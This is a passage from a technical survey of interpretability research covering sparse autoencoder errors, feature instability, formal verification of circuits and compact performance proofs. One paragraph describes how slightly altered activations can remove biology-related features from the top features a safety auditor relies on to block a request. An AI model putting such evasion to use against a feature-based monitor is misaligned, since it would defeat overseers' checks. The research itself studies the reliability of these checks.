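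The part of the error that no linear function predicts may be harder to remove. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew when the number of active features was fixed. If this pattern continues, larger dictionaries alone will never eliminate it. Engels and colleagues tried a better method of choosing which features to activate, and it reduced the total error slightly but left this part almost unchanged. The outputs of autoencoders on earlier components predicted some of this part, though at most about 10% of the total error.

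Training autoencoders on a narrower domain seems to reduce the predictable part of their error. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained only on clinical text leave smaller errors on such text than general-purpose ones do, and a linear function can predict less of the remaining error.

### Whether the errors affect behaviour

The errors affect what the model predicts. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

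In an earlier experiment, replacing GPT-2's activity with a reconstruction changed its predictions much more than moving the activity the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that the model was unusually sensitive to the reconstruction's errors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, thought the comparison was unfair because real activity varies far more in some directions than in others. They compared the errors with moves in more realistic directions, calculated as the difference between two activity vectors. The effects were then much closer in size, although this varied from layer to layer.

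The errors disrupt the model about as much as a realistic change of the same size, so they can't be dismissed as noise that has no effect, though they probably aren't concentrated on the model's weak points.

As with transcoders, reconstructing activity more accurately doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are better preserved. *ReSAE* (2026) trains each autoencoder on the part of a layer's activity that a linear function of earlier layers' activity can't predict. These autoencoders explain less of the variation in activity than ordinary ones, but they preserve the model's predictions better when they replace several layers together.

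### Features that change between training runs

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, retraining it from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features from separate runs and counted a pair as shared if its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller autoencoders on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

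Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful. Rarely active features were the least likely to reappear. The overlap between runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported training that was robust to different random starting points. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in autoencoders that penalise the total strength of their features than in the newer *TopK* type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

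Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details.

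The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activity space, so they weren't random either. Similarly, two people can each give a complete description of a location on a map using different directions, one by its distance north and east and the other by its distance north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data but don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

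More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Pooling features from several runs and keeping those most likely to reappear gave a more stable dictionary that reconstructed activity about equally well. Such a dictionary would be a better starting point for a translation, but it could still be incomplete. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the importance of unstable features by their average effect, and a feature that matters on one input in a million barely changes that average.

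### Readable features in random networks

Automatic interpretability scores are a common way to judge features. A language model reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes an explanation, and a model then uses that explanation to predict where the feature is active in other text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for Pythia models and for copies of them with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for the larger models, even though the random copies can't predict text.

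One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

so the same features are active, in new directions. A feature that responds to the word "lion" can therefore survive in a random network, and "responds to the word lion" would be a correct explanation of it. But it describes the text, not anything the network learned.

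Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something of value in trained models. A different measurement did separate trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. The stability test of Gerasimov and colleagues also separates them, since few features reappeared between runs on a randomly initialised GPT-2.

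Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random instead. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing what the model knows, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One version required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the feature can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. The results still show that good scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

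### Sorting what was discarded

When a disagreement turns up, researchers can put back one omitted part at a time and see which one restores the original's answer, as Zhang and colleagues did with attention heads. What a translation discards falls into five kinds, which can overlap:

| What the translation discards | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Low-variance directions | Use systematically different inputs, then restore the missing directions one by one |
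| Rare cases | Sample each rare kind of input separately |
| Interactions | Change two features together and compare the effect with the sum of their separate effects |
| Backup routes | Disable the main route in both systems and compare them again |
| Graded confidence | Compare full probabilities, especially where the original's decision was close |

A translation can easily lose low-variance directions because many methods rank directions by how much activity varies along them. Suppose activity typically varies by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another. The smaller variation accounts for only 0.01% of the total variance, but if a later layer multiplies it by 1,000, it can determine the answer.

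Korznikov and colleagues showed that autoencoders can miss nearly all rare features. They created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, the most common active about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, so rarity caused many of its earlier misses.

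A test that changes one feature at a time cannot detect interactions between features. In a steering experiment in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), adding up the features' separate effects left 64% of the model's response unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%.

A backup route may have little effect on a network's output for ordinary inputs. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, some heads copy the name mainly when researchers disable the heads that normally do so. A translation without these backup heads could match the original closely until someone edits the network.

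Tests that disable or overwrite parts of a network need careful interpretation. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping part of a layer's activity can send a signal through neurons that have no effect in normal use, and they called the results illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that their definition of an illusion is too broad. In a network with three hidden neurons, a swap counts as an illusion under that definition even when it changes only the neuron that carries the input to the output.

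A translation can keep a model's top answer but lose its graded confidence, which makes close decisions fragile. Zhang and colleagues tested a circuit with 2% of the connections of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice science questions. The circuit matched 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors. It matched only 46.7% of the right answers that the model chose by margins as narrow as those of its errors, so on these questions it had trouble with close decisions in general. On the name-completion task, the gap between right answers and errors remained after the same adjustment for margin, so those circuits missed the errors specifically.

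## Proving agreement with a solver

A solver can determine whether the original and the translation disagree anywhere on a declared domain, a question that a deliberate search leaves open. If the solver runs out of time, the question remains unanswered.

### Turning agreement into a query

To check delta-equivalence, we give the same input to the original $f$ and the translation $g$, subtract their outputs, and ask whether any allowed input makes the difference too large:

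$$\exists\, x \in X:\quad |f_i(x) - g_i(x)| > \delta \quad \text{for some output } i$$

Feeding two networks the same input and subtracting their outputs gives one larger network, so tools that check single networks can handle the query. This combination is usually called a *difference network* and is unrelated to the parity network of that name in the first section. If no $x$ satisfies the formula, $f$ and $g$ are delta-equivalent on $X$. If only the decision matters, the solver searches for an input on which the two networks' top answers differ.

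The two parity networks from the first section make a small example. They agree whenever the hidden number $h$ and the bit $b$ are 0 or 1. Now let both take any value between 0 and 1, and subtract one network from the other:

$$d(h,b) = \text{ReLU}(h+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h+b-1) - \text{ReLU}(h-b) - \text{ReLU}(b-h)$$

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Which it does depends only on whether $h+b$ exceeds 1 and whether $h$ exceeds $b$, so there are four cases, and in each one $d$ is a linear formula. For example, if $h+b \le 1$ and $h \ge b$, then $d = (h+b)-(h-b) = 2b$. In this case $b$ is at most 0.5, so $d$ reaches its maximum of 1 at $h=b=0.5$, where one network outputs 1 and the other 0. The other cases have the same maximum. The two networks match perfectly on bits, but they are delta-equivalent on the whole square only if $\delta$ is at least 1.

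### What makes the query expensive

Four cases are easy to check by hand, but every ReLU that could go either way can double the number. A hundred of them give up to $2^{100}$ cases, about a thousand billion billion billion. Verifiers cut this down by first working out the range of values that can reach each ReLU. If the whole range is positive or the whole range is negative, the branch is fixed. For the rest they replace the ReLU with a band between two parallel lines. When $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the band is

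$$\text{ReLU}(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$$

Bands are quick to compute but loose. Suppose the original and the translation both compute ReLU($x$), so their true difference is always 0. Bounding each one separately shows only that both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference could be as large as 1. Subtracting the bands instead cancels the $0.5x$ terms and lowers the limit to 0.5. Only splitting the problem into positive and negative $x$ gives exactly 0. The leading verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting until they reach an answer or run out of time.

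Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. These products stay nonlinear however finely we split the inputs. Softmax adds exponentials, and layer normalisation adds a square root and a division. Replacing softmax with *sparsemax* removes the exponentials but not the products. Sparsemax also gives some positions exactly zero weight. For example, it turns scores of 1, 0.6 and −1 into weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

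In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) counted the logical statements a solver needed for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that learned to close quotation marks. The solver needed about 113,000 statements for each connection in the circuit with a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation, and 66,000 without any normalisation. Replacing the query-key matching with short programs reduced this to 31,000.

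### What is known about its complexity

Once someone has guessed the branch of every ReLU in a network, checking for a counterexample means solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to show that deciding whether a network can reach a given set of outputs is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. It also shows that this problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any in that class, even for very simple networks.

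Comparing two networks is no easier. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least a given amount is NP-complete, so proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. Comparing top answers needs a slightly different argument, because one score has to be strictly higher than another. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves NP-completeness for checks with such strict inequalities.

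According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same function is easy if they have one hidden layer and coNP-complete if they have two or more. However, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast test for networks that have a restricted "bottleneck" shape and no special coincidences among their weights. With arbitrary weights, the problem is coNP-hard even for that shape.

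NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every input unless P = NP, but it doesn't establish how slow the best method must be. To bound the running time, researchers have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three terms each, and $2^{o(n)}$ grows more slowly than any exponential function of $n$. The paper on counting linear regions used the hypothesis to rule out fast counting methods, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains how it leads to other lower bounds on running time.

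The exponential time hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow reported OpenAI's refutation in "The Exponential Time Refutation", an October 2026 post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm found by an internal Claude model, with a formal proof in Lean. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis or its strong form are no longer supported. The NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results do not depend on it and still hold.

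Verifiers have not become any faster as a result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm starts to do better than trying every assignment only at $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hardness results describe the worst case, and small networks are often manageable in practice. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits in image networks. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same image, and fix everything outside the circuit at zero. The verifier then has to prove that

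$$|f(z)_k - f_C(z)_k| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of a given image}$$

where $f$ is the full network, $f_C$ the circuit and $k$ the correct class. Starting from the full network, the method tries to remove each component in turn and removes it only if the proof still goes through. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same procedure with a check on the sampled images alone. Each circuit had to work for three images and their surroundings:

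| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampled check | Share of those circuits that held over the region | Circuit size, proved | Time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
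| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A filter is a pattern detector that an image network applies across the whole picture. The sampled check took under a third of a second on average, but most of its circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. The percentages exclude the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier timed out after 45 seconds. Adding one to three components usually made the guarantee hold.

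The guarantee covers only the score of the correct class, which can still move by up to 2 for digits and photographs and up to 5 for traffic signs. The other scores can change freely, so the top answer isn't guaranteed to stay the same. The guarantee also holds only for small changes to the input, such as 0.01 per input value for digits. When Hadad and colleagues widened this to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons, so they were barely simpler than the full network.

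### Values outside the circuit, and what "minimal" means

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the activity outside it, as the previous section showed. Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee removes this dependence within limits, by requiring the circuit to stay within the tolerance whatever values the rest of the network takes as its own input varies over a region. Circuits found by replacing outside activity with zeros or averages met this condition between 33% and 63% of the time. Certified circuits always met it, but for the photograph network they took 90 minutes each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average.

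The third family of guarantees is about size. A circuit can contain a smaller correct circuit even when removing any single component breaks it, so the common practice of calling such a circuit minimal can be misleading. For example, suppose a circuit uses XOR to combine three components that compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any one component gives wrong answers, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a correct circuit with one component.

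Removing components one at a time avoids this trap if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit must satisfy both of the earlier guarantees together and two conditions are met. The region for the outside values must include the region for the inputs, and mixing activity from different inputs must always produce a state that the network can reach. The second condition is demanding, and one of the parity networks above fails it. Its units ReLU($h-b$) and ReLU($b-h$) can each be positive, but never at the same time, so mixing activity from two inputs can create a state that the network never reaches.

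Solvers can also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. If removing a certain group of components breaks the full network's behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of every such group is therefore a lower limit on circuit size. Some of the digit circuits matched this limit.

None of this changes the original network, so the theorems apply to it directly. But the work is limited in scale, since the digit network has 10,479 parameters and none of the four networks is a transformer.

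### Sparse features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the same approach to language models, one layer at a time. They first asked whether the readable features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They took the 20 strongest features before and after, and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. If 15 features are in both lists, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The table gives the average over layers when one word changes to a synonym and when a language model rewrites the sentence:

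| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rewritten | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

These overlaps are lower than the real paraphrases alone would give. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activity on all the paraphrases and computed the smallest box containing it, with each coordinate free to vary independently. They then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If a sentence has two versions that differ in all of GPT-2's 768 coordinates, the box has $2^{768}$ corners, only two of which come from real sentences.

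Their main example has the same weakness. For a request to "culture a sample", four of the top eight features relate to biology, and a safety auditor might use them to block the request. The search found a point in the region around the paraphrases where all four drop out of the top eight, but that point need not be the activity of any actual sentence. The result shows that someone who can alter the activity slightly could mislead the auditor, but it is weaker evidence that changing "someone" to "somebody" would do so.

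### Verified gaps, layer by layer

The same boxes are the declared domain for a proof. For a transcoder, Ladner and Althoff subtract its output from that of the original MLP and look for the smallest bound $\delta$ on the difference that the verifier can certify over the whole box. For an autoencoder, they subtract the reconstruction from the original activity. The largest difference found by an attack is a lower bound on the true worst case, and the certified $\delta$ is an upper bound.

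The main obstacle is the number of features, 24,576 in the GPT-2 stand-ins. However, a stand-in has only one nonlinear layer between two matrices. Once the verifier has replaced each feature's activation function with a band of slope $m_i$, everything except the error terms collapses into a single matrix

$$M = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{diag}(m)\,W_{\text{enc}}$$

with only 768 rows and columns. The verifier can subtract this from the corresponding matrix for the MLP, just as the $0.5x$ terms cancelled in the example above. For GPT-2 this makes the calculation about 32 times cheaper than tracking every feature separately. A typical sentence took 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop.

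For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1, the certified difference was typically below 1 in every coordinate, but it was much larger at later layers. The lower and upper limits on the worst-case difference both rose with depth, so the loose verifier can't be the only reason. In Llama 3.2 1B, at layer 1, the median worst-case difference is between 0.055 and 0.225 for a single synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 for a rewritten sentence. The second range is wide partly because this autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features. Over a box that covers the rewritten sentences, the verifier could not determine for 131,037 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features whether they would be among the 32.

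Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an extra penalty on the size of the set of possible differences. This *verification-aware training* lowered the certified limit by about 90%. It also made the autoencoder sparser, with 14 features active on an unaltered sentence instead of 74. However, the autoencoder reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less well.

The gap is still large after a 90% reduction. The median certified limit after training was about 50 per coordinate for boxes that typically extend 0.69 in each direction, and a quarter of the sentences had limits above 800. Training also worsened the limits for very small boxes, raising the median from 11 to 30 when every coordinate could move by only 0.01. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the usual trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness to altered ones.

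### How many features provably survive

The verifier's ranges also show which features must stay in the top 20 throughout a box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible strength. Even after retraining, this test proves this for only two or three of the original 20.

Ladner and Althoff think these failures come mostly from the original model, since changing one word to a synonym altered GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. If the model's computation changes, a faithful set of features should change too. Their explanation is plausible, but the test also covers every point in the box, and it compares each feature's worst case with every competing feature's best case, even if no single input produces both. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a feature would drop out.

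These proofs can't yet be combined into a proof about a whole model. To chain them, everything one block can output would have to fit inside the box for the next block. The boxes are too small for that, by a factor of about five at layer 6, and larger boxes would loosen the bounds further. If the verifier instead propagates a set of sentences through the model from the start, its bounds become too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining the model itself, block by block, to keep its outputs in a tighter range.

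### Circuits that are almost exact

Somani ran into a different obstacle, which was finding a circuit that deserved a proof in the first place. The tasks were to close a quotation with the right kind of mark and a bracket with the right kind of bracket. The circuit $C$ has to satisfy four properties over a declared list of prompts:

| Property | What the solver has to establish |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every prompt, $C$ makes the same choice as a simple reference program |
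| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same choice |
| Necessity | For each connection, removing it from $C$ changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | Moving every number in the final residual stream by up to $\epsilon$ never changes the choice |

In the 8,000-parameter model, circuits with three and six connections passed on all 128 inputs of each task. Somani then moved to a model the size of GPT-2 small and looked for circuits by removing connections. Each candidate had to match the correct answers on all the prompts used to find it, and then on fresh prompts:

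| Round | Prompts used to find the circuit | Quotation marks, fresh prompts | Brackets, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 2 | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 3 | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

These scores are excellent by ordinary standards, but one counterexample refutes a claim about every prompt. The perfect bracket result in the last round came from a circuit with 340 connections that used all 144 of the model's attention heads. The two tasks need almost the same algorithm, so the difference probably comes from how this model happens to distribute the computation across its components.

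A solver can find such failures without new prompts. In another experiment, Somani fitted a small ReLU network to a circuit's outputs and used a solver to compare a short program with that network. The program for quotation marks had matched every example in the data set, but the solver found a three-token input on which the program chose a double mark and the network chose a single one. The input was a double quotation mark with an exclamation mark on each side. A program for brackets passed the same check. Passing proves that the program agrees with the small network, but the proof extends to the circuit only if the network and the circuit agree on the whole domain.

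### Building a model that can be proved

Since the circuits that Somani extracted were either inexact or too large, Somani changed the model until one of them could be verified. The method, *verified distillation*, took several steps:

1. Train a model of GPT-2's size with sparsemax in place of softmax and LeakyReLU, which has two linear pieces, in place of GPT-2's smooth activation function.
2. Remove all 25 layer normalisations by fine-tuning, which raised the prediction loss by 0.0087.
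3. Replace the query-key matching in two attention heads with short programs that choose where to look from the tokens and their positions.
4. Freeze every other weight and retrain only the matrices that determine what those two heads copy.
5. Extract the circuit again and verify it.

The final circuit has three connections. The token embeddings feed the first MLP, the MLP feeds one of the program heads, and that head feeds the output. It has the same general structure as the circuit Gao and colleagues found for closing strings in their sparse model. The final circuit passed all four tests on 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark.

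The whole proof took 67 seconds, because almost nothing was left to solve. For any one prompt, the program head's choice of position is fixed. The verifier works out the sign of every neuron's input in exact fractions, which fixes each branch, and the circuit then reduces to two exact scores. Robustness follows from a formula. If the right answer leads by a margin $m$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the output weights of the right and wrong answers, the choice is safe as long as no number in the final residual stream moves by as much as

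$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|}$$

A lead of 0.6 with weights that differ by 40 in total gives 0.015, and the smallest value across the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

Somani acknowledges that running 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the choices. The proof adds the guarantee about continuous changes to the residual stream, which no list of tests could cover, but it doesn't extend to prompts outside those 1,280. The solver found a counterexample among them, a synthetic input of at most three tokens, and no held-out prompts remained to measure how well the circuit generalizes.

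The theorem is about the rebuilt model, and Somani obtained exact agreement by giving up any guarantee about the earlier one. Somani does not claim that the neural attention in the earlier model worked like the program that replaced it, or that the earlier model contained a three-connection circuit. Hadad and colleagues and Ladner and Althoff left the original network unchanged, and Ladner and Althoff retrained only its stand-in. Their bounds therefore hold for a network that already existed, though some of those bounds are disappointing.

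This is a reasonable trade for a developer willing to deploy the rebuilt model. Its perplexity was 25.57, compared with 24.67 before the programs were inserted, but Somani didn't test it on other benchmarks. The proof is useful to someone who keeps using the earlier model only if separate evidence shows that the two models behave alike.

### The backup route

The rebuilt model also had another way of closing quotations. Somani first tried retraining the whole model after installing the programs. The retrained model learned to answer every prompt correctly, but it gave the same answers with both program heads switched off, so the programs weren't responsible for the behaviour.

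This bypass existed before retraining. In the original model, with no programs installed, switching off the same two heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. Switching off the entire extracted circuit left 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. With the programs installed but not yet trained, the full model made 23 errors, all among the 24 prompts that the backup route got wrong, so the programs made a difference on only one prompt.

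Somani addressed this by freezing every weight outside the program heads. Switching those heads off therefore leaves the rest of the network exactly as it was before training, which proves that the training created no new bypass. The old bypass is still there, since the trained model got all 1,280 prompts right with the program heads on and 1,256 right with them off.

Removing any of the three connections breaks 640 prompts in the isolated circuit, but switching off both program heads in the full model breaks 24. Each connection is therefore necessary to the circuit but, on most prompts, not to the full model. If someone edited the verified circuit to change how the model closes quotations, the backup route might still produce the old answer.

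### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

Somani's proof treats the weights as exact fractions, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every step. The order of operations then affects the result, so two networks that are equal in exact arithmetic can produce different outputs. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, numbers have eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 2 once gives 258.

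Somani ran into this problem when removing the layer normalisations. The last step merges leftover constants into neighbouring weights. This shouldn't change the output, but in bfloat16 the merged model looked quite different from the unmerged one. When Somani did the merging in 64-bit arithmetic and the comparison in 32-bit, no score differed by more than 0.00007. For the final circuit, the largest difference between the exact scores and the scores from the software that runs the model was about one part in a hundred million. Somani measured this difference on particular hardware and doesn't claim that it covers every machine.

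For a finite list of prompts, people can account for rounding by running every prompt on the machine they intend to use, provided its results are repeatable. A continuous region contains far too many inputs for this, so the proof needs a bound on the rounding error. Let $\rho$ now denote the most that rounding can move any output of either network. Two networks that are delta-equivalent in exact arithmetic then differ by at most $\delta + 2\rho$ on the machine.

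The robustness result provides part of such a bound for Somani's circuit. Rounding in the earlier layers can't change the choice if it moves each number in the final residual stream by at most 0.01. Only the last multiplication, from the residual stream to the two scores, would need its own rounding bound.

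## Proving performance through the interpretation

Proving that a translation always agrees with the original is hard, and it is often more than people need. If they want to know how often a network gets its task right, they can try to prove that directly and use the interpretation only to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this approach. Their theorems put a lower limit $b$ on a network's accuracy:

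$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(x) \text{ is correct}\big] \ge b$$

A proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network gives $b$. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

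The theorem applies to the original network, because the program has to account for every way the network departs from the interpretation. A wrong interpretation can lower $b$, even to zero, but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof of a useless bound. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but its proof is as long as any proof of this kind needs to be. A good interpretation should allow a much shorter proof than that while keeping $b$ high, so proof length and $b$ together measure the interpretation's quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this approach with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and consider it promising because it accounts for many qualities of a good explanation, including simplicity, which interpretability methods often neglect.

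### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The answer comes from the last position. If we ignore some small effects of the numbers' order, the 64 output scores are

$$\sum_j A_j\,C(t_j) + D(t_4)$$

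where $A_j$ is the attention that the last position pays to the number $t_j$, $C(t_j)$ is what the head adds to the scores when it copies from $t_j$, and $D(t_4)$ is what the last number adds directly, bypassing the head.

The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, whatever the last number is. Copying from a number then raises its score an average of about 21.7 above the others. The direct path matters little; its entries are about 2.5.

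Suppose the input is 21, 20, 5, 3. The head gives 77.5% of its attention to 21 and 22.5% to 20, so with these average values 21 leads 20 by 0.55 × 21.7, or about 11.9. The input 21, 20, 20, 20 is much harder. The head gives 53.4% of its attention to 21 and splits the rest among the three 20s, so the lead is only about 1.5, and a direct path that favours 20 could reverse it.

There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The brute-force proof runs the network on all of them, which takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion.

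### Checking three numbers at a time

The structure of attention makes a much shorter proof possible. Fix the last number, and compare the right answer with some wrong answer $w$. Let $s_j$ be the attention score of $t_j$ before softmax, $c_j$ the amount by which copying from $t_j$ favours $w$ over the right answer, and $d$ the amount by which the direct path does. Softmax divides each $e^{s_j}$ by their sum, which is positive, so we can multiply through by that sum. The network then prefers $w$ exactly when

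$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(c_j + d) > 0$$

Each number now contributes its own term, regardless of the other numbers, so the total for 50, 30, 10, 20 is halfway between the totals for 50, 30, 30, 20 and 50, 10, 10, 20. If the network gets both of those inputs right, both totals are negative for every $w$, so it also gets 50, 30, 10, 20 right.

The cubic proof, as Gross and colleagues call it, only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. That leaves at most $64^3$ combinations, or 262,144, with a few cases for each. The proof assumes the worst order of the numbers each time. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The networks also get nearly all of the remaining inputs right, but this proof can't show that.

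Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. They group together all the numbers at least some chosen distance below the largest, and assume that copying from any of them does as much damage as copying from the worst one. This weakens the proven guarantee only slightly if the interpretation is right, because a number five below the largest gets only about 0.2% as much attention as the largest does.

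| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, averages not separated | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention path | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
| The same, with a cruder error limit | 28.4% | $2^{22}$ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with a cruder error limit | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |

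### Assuming the worst about the rest

Circuit tests replace the parts of a network that an interpretation leaves out with zeros or averages, but a proof has to use the values that harm performance most, because the theorem must hold whatever those parts do. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. The proof is short because the program doesn't compute what the omitted parts actually do.

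The bound therefore depends heavily on how carefully the program bounds the harm. Suppose it must find the smallest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but can examine only two variables at a time. Let $f$ be 10 when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$, and let $g$ be 0 when $y = 1$ and 10 when $y = 2$. The sum is always 10, but minimising $f$ and $g$ separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses $y = 2$ for $f$ and $y = 1$ for $g$.

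The remedy is to move the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first function. In this example, $f$ plus that average is always 10 and nothing is left over, so the limit is exact. The trick works when $g$ depends mostly on $y$, and the researchers use the interpretation to find where it does. Without it, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for the same amount of computation.

A similar collapse occurs when the program simplifies the direct path. It keeps the main pattern of the path's weight matrix and limits the effect of the rest. Only differences between two answers' scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. If the leftover part is a product of matrices $AB$, then for any row $r$ and any two answers $i$ and $j$,

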